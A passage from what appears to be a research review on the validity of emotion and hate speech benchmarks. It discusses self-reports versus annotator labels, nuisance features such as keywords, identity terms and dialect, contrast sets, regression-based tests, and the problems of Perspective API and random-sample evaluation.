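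The study covers one model and one consultation, but research on emotions supports a similar conclusion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Depending on the emotion, agreement with the authors ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The models' labels matched the authors' more closely than the human annotators' did, with an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author and 0.28 for others. If a benchmark used the human annotators' labels as its answers, a model could therefore lose points for correctly identifying the author's emotion.

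Close agreement among annotators does not show that the writer felt the emotion they labelled. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people chatted with what they were told was a customer service bot and then labelled their own messages from one conversation. Three outside annotators reached an alpha of 0.61 with one another overall and 0.96 for gratitude. They probably agreed about gratitude because customers type "thank you", which people may do out of politeness. The customers' own labels are also an imperfect standard, because the customers were untrained and were acting out invented problems. The paper also cites an earlier study by Troiano and others, in which people described events that had caused them a particular emotion. Readers agreed more with one another than with the writers about how the writers had judged those events.

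Sometimes a text lacks the information needed to predict the outside measure. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had GPT models read about 10,000 comments from baseball fans and guess the 0–10 rating each fan had given the game. With the better of two prompts, GPT-4.1 came within one point 69% of the time. Always guessing 9 would also do well, because it would be within a point for the roughly half of fans who chose 9 or 10 and for everyone who chose 8. When comments mentioned practical problems, such as queues or parking, the capable models came within a point only 42–44% of the time, because many fans complained about these problems and still rated the day highly. A better prompt partly corrected the models' tendency to guess too low, but no prompt can recover a judgement that the fan did not write down.

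Self-reports are the right standard only when a dataset claims to measure what writers feel or believe. Li, Zhou and colleagues accept that outside annotators are suited to labeling hate speech, where readers' perceptions matter. A hate speech label describes the message, so it can be correct even if the writer sincerely denies that the message is hateful.

### How social scientists check language models' labels

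Few researchers look for evidence of this kind. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals for cases where researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept. They found 50 such tasks, mostly labelling text, in 27 papers.

In 22 of the papers, covering 39 tasks, researchers compared the model's output with a "gold standard", a set of measurements they accepted as correct. They reported no validation for eight tasks. For 28 of the 42 tasks with reported validation, they relied on a single kind of evidence.

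The gold standards varied greatly in quality. For 30 tasks they came from human annotators, who ranged from specialists to students and crowdworkers. Researchers did not report agreement between annotators for six tasks, and some who did report it found only low or moderate agreement. One comparison used 50 posts to check the labels for 68,000. If 2% of the 68,000 belonged to a rare category, a random sample of 50 would contain about one post from it.

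For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another program, and sometimes with people too. This comparison is weak evidence unless someone has validated the other program for the same purpose. Researchers who used an off-the-shelf tool, such as software that counts emotional words, did not validate it in six of eight tasks. Those who built or adapted their own tool always tested it.

Most of these gold standards are fresh human ratings or something weaker, by the ranking above. In 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers defined the concept with at most a word or short phrase, so even close agreement between the model and the annotators wouldn't show what they agreed about. Desai, Card and Jacobs warn that new systems that rely on earlier measurements can inherit their flaws.

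### When no trusted measure exists

Dataset builders can fairly object that if agreement with an external instrument is the best evidence, many useful datasets can never have it. Psychologists have spent decades developing scales for sexism, but nobody has a validated instrument for measuring how hateful a forum post is. In the audit of 17 papers, the only full mark for convergent validity went to a study of teaching, a field that already collects outcomes such as satisfaction ratings.

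For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl proposed combining several imperfect measures with different weaknesses. Hate labels, for example, can be compared with ratings from the people a post targets, moderators' decisions and records of who left a forum. Targets may miss coded insults, moderators follow company policy, and people leave forums for many reasons. If the labels agree with all three measures, a single shared fault is unlikely to explain the agreement. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) similarly describes construct validity as a continuing process of testing.

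Researchers can also build the missing instrument, as psychologists once did for sexism, or claim only that their labels record how trained annotators applied a particular codebook. The objection is a good reason not to require an external instrument for publishing a dataset, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the labels measure hate.

A harder problem is that an outside measure may capture a related but different construct. A low correlation between tweet labels and a sexism scale could mean that the labels are bad, or that people with sexist attitudes often don't express them on Twitter. Such a result is easier to interpret if researchers state in advance how strong a correlation they expect and why.

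### A study that could settle it

For sexism, the necessary pieces already exist. Researchers could recruit several hundred forum users who agree to share their posts and fill in a sexism scale twice, a few weeks apart. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how reliable the scale is in this group. Trained annotators would label the posts using a codebook, without seeing the scale scores. Women who use similar forums would rate how demeaning they found each post, and other readers would rate how rude it was.

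Readers rate individual posts, but the scale measures people, so researchers would average the labels over many posts by each author before comparing them with the scale. They would also calculate the expected correlation beforehand. If the labels have a reliability of 0.67 and the women's ratings 0.8, a true correlation of 0.8 should appear as about 0.59.

If the labels correlate with the women's ratings at about that level and much less with rudeness, they probably measure sexism in messages. A weak correlation with the authors' scale scores would then matter only to someone using the labels to study attitudes. If the labels correlate equally with the women's ratings and rudeness, the annotators may have been labelling rudeness. This comparison is a small version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) recommends the matrix for language measures, but cautions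 that such methods can show only whether underlying constructs exist and how many.

Hate speech would need one more step, because it has no established scale. Members of several targeted groups could rate a few thousand posts, and researchers would first have to show that these ratings are reliable and predict something else, such as which posts people report or which conversations they leave. Annotators could then label the same posts using each existing dataset's codebook. A codebook would fail if its labels matched the targeted groups' ratings no better than a list of slurs did, however well its annotators agreed with each other.

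## How keywords and other nuisance features are ruled out

Comparing a hate speech codebook with a list of slurs is useful because the list is so crude, but slurs are only one of many nuisance features. Topics, group names, dialects and the habits of the people who wrote the texts have all been proxies for the construct in published datasets.

Nuisance features can enter a dataset when posts are collected or when they are labeled. Searching for posts by keyword can produce a misleading mixture even if every label is right, and adding other posts can correct that. Annotators who misread a dialect give posts wrong labels however the posts were collected, and those posts then have to be labeled again.

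### Keywords and topics

Teams seldom label a random sample of posts, because it would contain very little abuse. One estimate is that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so 10,000 random tweets might include only ten. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) describes two alternatives. Some teams start with a random sample and add posts that are more likely to be abusive, such as those by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. Others use what the paper calls biased sampling, choosing topics or search terms that tend to attract abuse.

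Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on six datasets. They also counted how many abusive posts in each dataset contained a word from a list of abusive words. The last column of the table shows the average result when the classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on the other five.

| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro-F1 on its own posts | Average macro-F1 on the other five |
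|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (several sites) | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner (several sites) | Biased | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Biased | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Biased | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, and the classifier's scores are mostly lower on datasets where such abuse is more common. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's dataset, on which the classifier scored 80.5 even though fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain an abusive word.

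Waseem and Hovy's search brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football matches, and these were often sexist. As a result, the words most strongly linked to the abusive label included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, which is closer to a random sample of Twitter, the ten words most strongly linked to that label were insults and swear words.

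Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most about 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered the score from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. These drops probably understate the problem, since the classifier could still use any topic words that remained.

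Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A program that had learned only that account's style would have appeared to detect racism very well.

The six datasets come from different sites and use different definitions, so the table alone doesn't show that sampling caused the poor transfer. The football test is better evidence because it confirmed a prediction of a specific mistake. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspect words and limiting the number of posts per author.

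Searching by keyword can also change which kinds of abuse a dataset contains, since a search for swear words will mostly find swearing. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets and finds that the more keyword-heavy a dataset is, the smaller its abusive class is relative to its merely offensive one.

### Names of groups

Google's Jigsaw unit found a similar problem in a classifier for toxic comments, which gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the share of toxic comments was similar to that in the test set, about 9.6%, more than half of the training comments containing the word were toxic, so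 a classifier that flagged the word would usually have been right.

To isolate the effect of identity terms, Dixon and colleagues put many of them into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. When a classifier gives different answers to two sentences from the same template, the identity term must be the cause.

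To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and a classifier could otherwise have learned to rely on length. The variation in false alarm rates between terms fell by 29%. When they added the same number of random passages as a control, the variation rose by about 5%.

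The repair made almost no difference on ordinary test comments, where the AUC (the chance that a random toxic comment ranks above a random harmless one) went from 0.960 to 0.959. The usual test had not revealed the fault because its comments came from the same source as the training comments and had the same imbalance.

### Dialect

When the nuisance feature is dialect, the labels themselves may be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. In the Davidson dataset, that estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on the dataset flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

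Keyword sampling could explain part of the correlation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Davidson and his co-authors had collected tweets with a list of terms from a hate speech database, and such a search might find different kinds of tweet in different dialects. However, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports racial bias in every dataset tested, and the bias tended to persist among tweets that contained the same keywords.

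Sap and colleagues tested the annotators more directly by asking separate groups of crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" with the tweet alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the instruction about race.

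Since the tweets were the same, the difference must come from how people judged them. The lower figures may still be wrong, because some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, and about three-quarters of the workers were white. Ratings from fluent speakers of the dialect would be a better standard.

### The habits of people who write test items

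When annotators write the texts as well as label them, their writing habits can reveal the labels. The best-known case is SNLI, a benchmark for natural language inference. Crowdworkers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote one sentence that must be true given the premise, one that might be true and one that must be false. A model has to classify each written sentence as one of these three kinds, which should be impossible without the premise.

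In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always choosing the most common answer would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later benchmark with more varied sources, it was right about 53% of the time.

The workers had also used shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, since sleep contradicts almost any activity. To write a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped a detail, so true sentences tended to be short. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors".

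Each label can still be correct. A sentence about sleeping, for example, does contradict one about running. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of examples, so checking labels one at a time, or measuring agreement on them, will not uncover it.

Questions also contain patterns specific to the people who wrote them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) gave the model BERT a code identifying the writer of each question. The code should not help a model that answers from knowledge of science, but it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers.

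Geva and colleagues also tested BERT on questions by writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, in all five groups of writers they tried. To check whether those writers had simply set harder questions, they took the most productive writers one at a time and moved a few of each person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliar style was a large part of the difficulty. MultiNLI showed little such effect, probably because it has far more examples and its work is spread more evenly over 380 writers. Vidgen and colleagues keep some annotators' work out of the training data in direct response to this problem.

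### Scoring the clues alone

Gururangan and colleagues' method, usually called a partial-input baseline, works for any benchmark whose items have several parts. A researcher removes a part that the task supposedly requires, trains a classifier on the rest, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, applied the method to ten inference datasets, and their classifiers were more accurate than this guess on six. One of the six contained sentences that a program had generated from an existing resource. The classifier scored 86.6% on it, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences, so human writers are not the only source of such clues.

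A hate speech post has no premise to remove, so the researcher gives the classifier only the suspected features, such as the post's length, its topic, and whether it contains a slur or names a group. Samory and colleagues' rule based on gendered words was a test of this kind. If such a classifier reproduces most of the labels, a model can score well without recognising hate.

A low score is less informative because it rules out only the features that the researcher thought of. A high score also needs some interpretation. Poliak and colleagues point out that a person can sometimes judge the second sentence from general knowledge, which is a legitimate part of understanding language even if it isn't inference.

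A clue in the data does not prove that a particular model relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which the word-based classifier had answered correctly, and hard items, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the model relies on the clues, but the hard items may also be hard for other reasons.

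*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premise only at test time, after training the models normally on MultiNLI. BERT and two similar models fell to about 35%, no better than guessing, while one older model scored 45%. The newer models evidently could not answer from the second sentence alone. But they might still have used clues in that sentence when both were present. An item without a premise is unlike anything in their training, so they may have given a default answer.

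### Contrast sets and hard negatives

A team can add texts in which a nuisance feature appears without its usual label, or the label without the feature, instead of measuring the feature's influence. A hard negative is a harmless text that looks hateful, such as a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. Hard negatives penalise a model that flags every slur, but they don't test whether it detects hate in polite language, which requires separate examples. Contrast sets go further by pairing each text with an edited version that has the opposite label.

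Whether the edits remove word clues depends on how people make them. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) examined edited texts that an earlier project had produced for two datasets. For each word, they tested whether it appeared with one label more often than chance would explain. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but almost none were in the edited questions. In the IMDb film reviews, about as many words were associated with a label after editing as before.

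Gardner and colleagues attribute the difference to how often an edit changed the label. For a typical word in BoolQ, the answer changed in about 43% of the edited questions that contained it, while in IMDb the label changed every time. When every edit reverses the label, a word that mostly appeared in positive reviews and was left in place will mostly appear in negative reviews afterwards, and a model can use that just as easily. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise changing the label about half the time, whichever words the edit affects.

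This advice applies to the edited texts on their own. When a dataset keeps both versions, as Vidgen and colleagues' does, a word that survives the edit appears once under each label, so its influence cancels out. The words changed by the edit remain associated with the label. Suppose 100 hateful texts each name a group and insult it. Annotators make 60 harmless by replacing the group with something like "the local council", and the other 40 by adding "not".

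| Word | Hateful originals that contain it | Harmless edits that contain it | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The group's name | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| "Not" | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The insult no longer predicts the label, but the group's name now predicts hate, the fault that Dixon and colleagues had to repair. The word "not" now predicts that a text is harmless. So a contrast set is good discriminant evidence for the features that its edits hold constant, and a team has to count the words afterwards to learn which features those are. The count takes minutes. It would also supply the statistics that were missing when Li and colleagues rated the hate speech dataset Partial for discriminant validity, and which kept it from a higher rating.

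Even a perfectly balanced contrast set mainly tests models. Whoever edits a post decides its new label, so the pairs don't show whether annotators who read the original posts were responding to hate or to slurs.

### Two regressions

Li and colleagues propose a test that applies to a measure itself, whether it consists of labels or a program's scores. It has two steps, both using regression, a method for predicting one quantity from several others. In the first, the researcher predicts the score from the nuisance features:

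score = a + g₁Z₁ + g₂Z₂ + … + error

Each Z is a nuisance feature, such as length, and each g is the weight that fits the data best. The result to look at is R², the share of the variation in the score that the features explain. The second step brings in an outside label for the same construct and predicts it twice, once from the nuisance features alone and once with the score added:

label = a + d₁Z₁ + d₂Z₂ + … + error

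label = a + b × score + d₁Z₁ + d₂Z₂ + … + error

If the second prediction is better than the first on new data, the score contains something about the construct that the nuisance features lack.

The invented dataset of 100 posts fails both steps. Its annotators labelled every post with a slur as hate, and no others, so slurs explain all the variation in the labels (R² = 1). However, slurs explain only about 14% of the variation in actual hatefulness (the square of the 0.375 correlation). The dataset fails the second step because the labels add no information about hate once we know which posts contain slurs.

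Real hate speech correlates with slurs and certain topics, so the right value of R² is rarely zero. A researcher needs some idea of how strong the true correlation is before calling an R² too high.

### The gratitude example

Li and colleagues demonstrate the test on GoEmotions, a collection of about 54,000 Reddit comments that annotators labelled for emotion. To score each comment for one emotion, gratitude, they built a program that uses a numerical summary of the comment to estimate how likely annotators were to have given it that label.

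Li and colleagues used two groups of nuisance features, style and topic. The style features were each comment's length, its exclamation and question marks, and its share of capital letters. For topic, they counted the words in each comment, gave rarer words more weight, and compressed the counts into a smaller set of numbers. Style alone explained very little of the variation in the score (R² = 0.0245), while topic alone explained most of it (R² = 0.7762). Combining the two raised R² only to 0.7768. They conclude that the nuisance features can largely reproduce the score.

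In the second step, the nuisance features alone predicted the gratitude label with an AUC of 0.9658. Adding the score raised the AUC to 0.9831, closing about half of the 0.0342 gap to a perfect AUC of 1.

The "topic" group comes from the words of the comments, and the highest-scoring comments include "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". Unless someone removed such words first, the group includes "thanks", which expresses gratitude rather than a topic. The AUC of 0.9658 supports this reading, since a subject such as cooking or football could hardly predict so reliably whether a comment's writer was grateful.

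The R² of 0.7762 is then ambiguous, because the score might follow either topics that happen to attract grateful comments, which would be a fault, or words of thanks, which is roughly what it should do. A better test would define topic without using words of thanks, for example by the forum where a comment appeared, and measure how far R² falls.

Even "thanks" is an imperfect sign of gratitude. The program gave a high score to a comment that sarcastically thanked someone and then called them ungrateful, and customers in the Land of Oz study may have typed "thank you" out of politeness. Polite formulas are a nuisance feature if gratitude is defined as a feeling, but not if it is defined as an act of thanking. The regression results therefore have to be interpreted differently under each definition, and choosing between the definitions requires a theory of gratitude.

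The example is also limited because it uses the same label that the program learned to predict, whereas Li and colleagues' protocol calls for an outside label. The improvement shows that the program captured something about the annotators' decisions beyond the listed features, but if the annotators had mistaken politeness for gratitude, the program would have learned their mistake and still passed.

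### How far to balance a dataset

The disagreement over "thanks" is part of a larger dispute. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a test of language understanding. Their example is "amazing", which usually signals a positive film review but can also appear in sarcasm or after "not". They argue that a competent reader considers the whole sentence, so a fair test should give no credit for spotting the word alone. By this standard, each word in a dataset with two labels should appear equally often with both.

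They also explain why ordinary collection will not give each word an even split between positive and negative sentences. Suppose a writer who thinks of a negative sentence containing "amazing" discards it some fraction r of the time and starts again. The share of sentences with the word that are positive is then 1 / (2 − r), or two-thirds if r is one half. Collecting more sentences from the same writers does not change that share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. If 60% of the sentences containing a word are positive, that share is two standard errors from an even split with 100 sentences and more than six with 1,000.

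In a very large dataset, even a 52% share would be statistically detectable, whether or not it mattered in practice. Still, Gardner and colleagues found that modest imbalances influence models. When they gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, its confidence in an answer differed on average by 8 to 15 percentage points between the words most and least strongly linked to that answer. Single-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect within a full sentence may be smaller.

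Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words does both too little and too much. It does too little because combinations of words can also reveal the label. In their example, the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But a model can memorise each phrase's label without understanding the phrase, and will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good".

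Balancing can be extended from single words to pairs, triples and longer combinations. A whole text is also a combination of words, so once the balancing reaches the length of the longest text, each complete text has to appear equally often with both labels, and a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful stopping point before then.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object to balancing because many of the correlations it removes are knowledge about the world. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else is right to assume so. A dataset balanced so that half the recipients are unhappy would train a model not to make that assumption. They would rather give models more context and let them decline to answer when it is insufficient, though they accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise.

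Each paper is persuasive about a different use of data. Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection applies mainly to training, where the data must have realistic proportions for a model to learn what is likely. A model doesn't learn from a test set, so it loses no knowledge if half the slurs in the set are harmless. Gardner and colleagues concede that the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to sort film reviews, but a nuisance when testing whether a machine understands them.

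For hate speech, one test set therefore cannot support every claim. To estimate how many mistakes a classifier will make on a forum, a team needs posts in the same proportions as on the forum, including how often slurs and hate occur together. The team needs a different test set, in which slurs do not predict hate, to show that the classifier recognises hate rather than slurs. It can report both results, and a large gap between them would show how much the classifier depends on slurs.

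### Shortcuts in current models

Most of these experiments used models that are now obsolete, and people now use benchmarks differently. In 2018 a model learned a dataset's clues from its training portion and then used them on the test portion. Many evaluations in 2026 give a general-purpose model instructions but no training examples, so it cannot learn that "commentator" predicts the sexism label in a particular dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended this change partly for that reason. Scores can still be distorted, however, because a model that ignores a nuisance feature will lose points if the labels follow that feature.

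Classifiers trained on a single dataset remain common, and they still appear to rely on shortcuts. In a review of the field published with their checklist in February 2026, Girón and colleagues cite analyses in which such classifiers focus on hate-associated words even where those words don't determine the correct label. They also cite evaluations in which performance drops sharply on other datasets, though differences in the datasets' definitions could explain part of that drop.

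General-purpose models do better on keywords, but they can still make errors related to the names of groups. GPT-6 Sol achieved a near-perfect result on HateCheck, which a program that flagged every slur or ignored every "not" could not do. Wang and Song found that Hy4 Preview tends to miss hateful statements about women. Dixon and colleagues designed their templates to expose this kind of effect, although here the error is a missed attack rather than a false alarm.

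Li and colleagues doubt that scale alone will remove such effects, because a larger model's numerical summary of a text preserves its topic and style along with everything else. Their concern is fair for methods that measure a construct by comparing these summaries. It applies less to a model that answers a direct question under a written definition, since the question specifies which information to use. Researchers still need to test whether the model uses the right information for each construct.

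Writers' habits are also a problem in benchmarks written by language models. A dataset written by one model resembles a dataset written by one person, so researchers cannot hold out some of the writers. If the model tends to write hateful posts as short outbursts and harmless ones as balanced paragraphs, a classifier can predict the label from length and tone. *PersonaHate*'s tests on other datasets offer some reassurance, since a classifier that had learned only these habits should fail on posts by people. More direct checks would be to train a classifier on only length, punctuation and common function words, or to use a test set written by a different model from the same instructions.

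### An experiment on the labels

Most of the existing evidence concerns classifiers, so it is still unclear whether a hate speech dataset's nuisance features also influenced its annotators. Sap and colleagues came closest to answering this question, but they changed what annotators knew about a tweet, not its wording.

Researchers could change the wording instead. They would first publish a list of features, sorted into those that belong to the construct under the codebook, those that do not, and those in dispute. Slurs would probably be in dispute, because some people think a slur alone makes a post hateful. Writers would then produce several versions of each of about a thousand real posts. In some versions they would keep the meaning and change a nuisance feature, such as by changing the dialect or moving the same insult from football to cooking. In others they would remove the hate and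 keep the dialect, topic and length.

Members of the targeted groups and fluent speakers of the dialects would check that each edit had kept or changed the meaning as intended. New annotators would then label the versions using the dataset's own codebook, and no annotator would see two versions of the same post. Some would label the unedited posts a second time, to show how much labels vary when nothing has changed.

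A dataset partly measures dialect if many more labels change when posts are put into another dialect than when the same posts are labeled twice, and the changes are mostly in one direction. Editing the hate out of posts labeled hateful should change nearly all of their labels. Where a label stays the same, the annotators were responding to something the edit left in place, and researchers can start looking for it in the list of features.

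The same labels would allow a fair version of Li and colleagues' regressions, with the targeted groups' judgements as the outside label. Researchers could run the regressions twice, once with slurs among the nuisance features and once without. If the dataset's labels pass both times, the dispute over slurs doesn't affect the dataset's validity. If they pass only when slurs are left out of the nuisance features, the dataset is suitable only for people who count slurs as part of hate.

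## What benchmark results alone cannot show

Rewriting a thousand posts and recruiting people to check them is slow and expensive, and a dataset's builder may reasonably question the need for it if models trained on the dataset already work well. If annotators had chosen labels at random, no model could predict the labels of unseen posts. If the labels followed an accident of one collection, such as the football tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, a model trained on them would do badly on posts from another team's collection. So a model that does well on several teams' datasets must have learned something that all their annotators responded to, which is probably hate, since every team set out to label hate speech.

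Most of this argument is sound. Successful transfer rules out random labels and many accidents of a single collection, which agreement between annotators does not. Chance can't explain the rise from 60% to 95% on HateCheck either. The last step is weak because the datasets often share definitions, platforms and search terms as well as hate, and a model can carry the effects of any of these from one dataset to the next.

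Mistakes shared by a model and human annotators can be detected only by comparing their labels with something else. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and others in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. The researchers also knew which daters had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated with the exchange of contact details at only about 0.12. Both ChatGPT and the raters had treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Without the data on contact details, their agreement would have looked like evidence that both were right. However, this is a single study, and exchanging contact details is an imperfect sign of attraction.

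### Perspective and the toxicity benchmarks

Research on toxic language relied on this kind of agreement for years. In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques, and the table shows how the other 223 use it.

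| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a model to compare with other models | 83 |
| To evaluate language models, for example by scoring their output | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To remove toxic text from training data | 29 |

Only the first group tested Perspective itself, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that even those tests could not show whether it measured toxicity. Some tests compared its scores with labels for hate speech or offensive language, which are different constructs. Others used toxicity labels, but these usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Perspective can score high on such a benchmark by reproducing the scheme, even if the scheme is a poor measure of toxicity.

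Jigsaw's annotation scheme did not match its published definition of a toxic comment. The definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Suppose that 30 of 100 comments are rude, 20 are likely to drive people away, and 10 are both. Only 10 comments meet the definition, but annotators could label 40 as toxic. A model that learned the scheme perfectly would get a perfect score on any benchmark labelled the same way, even though 30 of the 40 comments it flagged would not meet the published definition.

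The claim that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to attract more replies. A comment can drive some people out of a discussion while drawing others in, so these results do not refute the definition. But they show that researchers need to check the claim against people's behaviour, even when annotators agree on the labels.

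Researchers also used Perspective's toxicity score to measure political incivility. When Gervais and others compared the score with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. This result undermines studies that used the score that way, but it does not prove that Perspective measured toxicity badly, because incivility and toxicity are different constructs.

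Jigsaw periodically retrained its toxicity-scoring model without assigning version numbers that researchers could cite. In 2023 Pozzobon and others used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, the large benchmark that Liu and colleagues had examined. The newer scores may well be more accurate, but anyone who compared a new language model's score with an older model's published score could have mistaken Jigsaw's retraining for progress in language models.

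Using Perspective for both training and evaluation made its errors even harder to notice. Some developers used Perspective to filter toxic text out of language models' training data, and researchers then used it to score language models' output. Perspective tends to flag African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, so the filter removes harmless text of both kinds, and a model trained on the remaining data will probably produce less of either. When researchers score that model with Perspective, the loss of this language counts as a reduction in toxicity. Researchers also trained classifiers on Perspective's labels and tested them against Perspective's scores, which rewarded the classifiers for reproducing Perspective's mistakes.

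Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new texts with it or verify old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will at least give new tools a fixed point of comparison. But agreement with those scores would not show that a new tool is accurate. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it would probably agree with Perspective even where both are wrong.

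Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own tests for bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that Perspective was worse than tools that outsiders cannot examine.

### Hate speech in a random sample of tweets

Perspective and other hate speech detectors also do much worse on ordinary posts than on benchmarks. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled randomly from the roughly 375 million tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. They drew 20,000 original tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

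Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, two general-purpose language models and publicly available hate speech classifiers. Average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

These figures exaggerate how much worse the models became. A model that ranks posts at random has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts, which is roughly 70% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the random tweets. A classifier's precision also falls when hateful posts are rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test set that is half hateful, 94% of the posts it flags are hateful. Among 100,000 tweets of which 700 are hateful, it flags 560 hateful tweets and 4,965 others, so only about 10% of its flags are correct. The classifier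 distinguishes hateful posts from others equally well in both cases, but a platform that deleted every flagged tweet would mostly delete ones that aren't hateful.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. Perspective's average precision fell from 58.9% on the academic datasets to 10.1% on the random tweets in English, but only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French. One likely reason is that French had only 2.5 offensive tweets for every hateful one, the lowest ratio in the study. Across all the samples, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best model ranked as most hateful were merely offensive, and this share tended to rise with the ratio of offensive to hateful tweets. The models had partly learned to detect offensiveness, which benchmarks with few offensive but harmless posts would not reveal.

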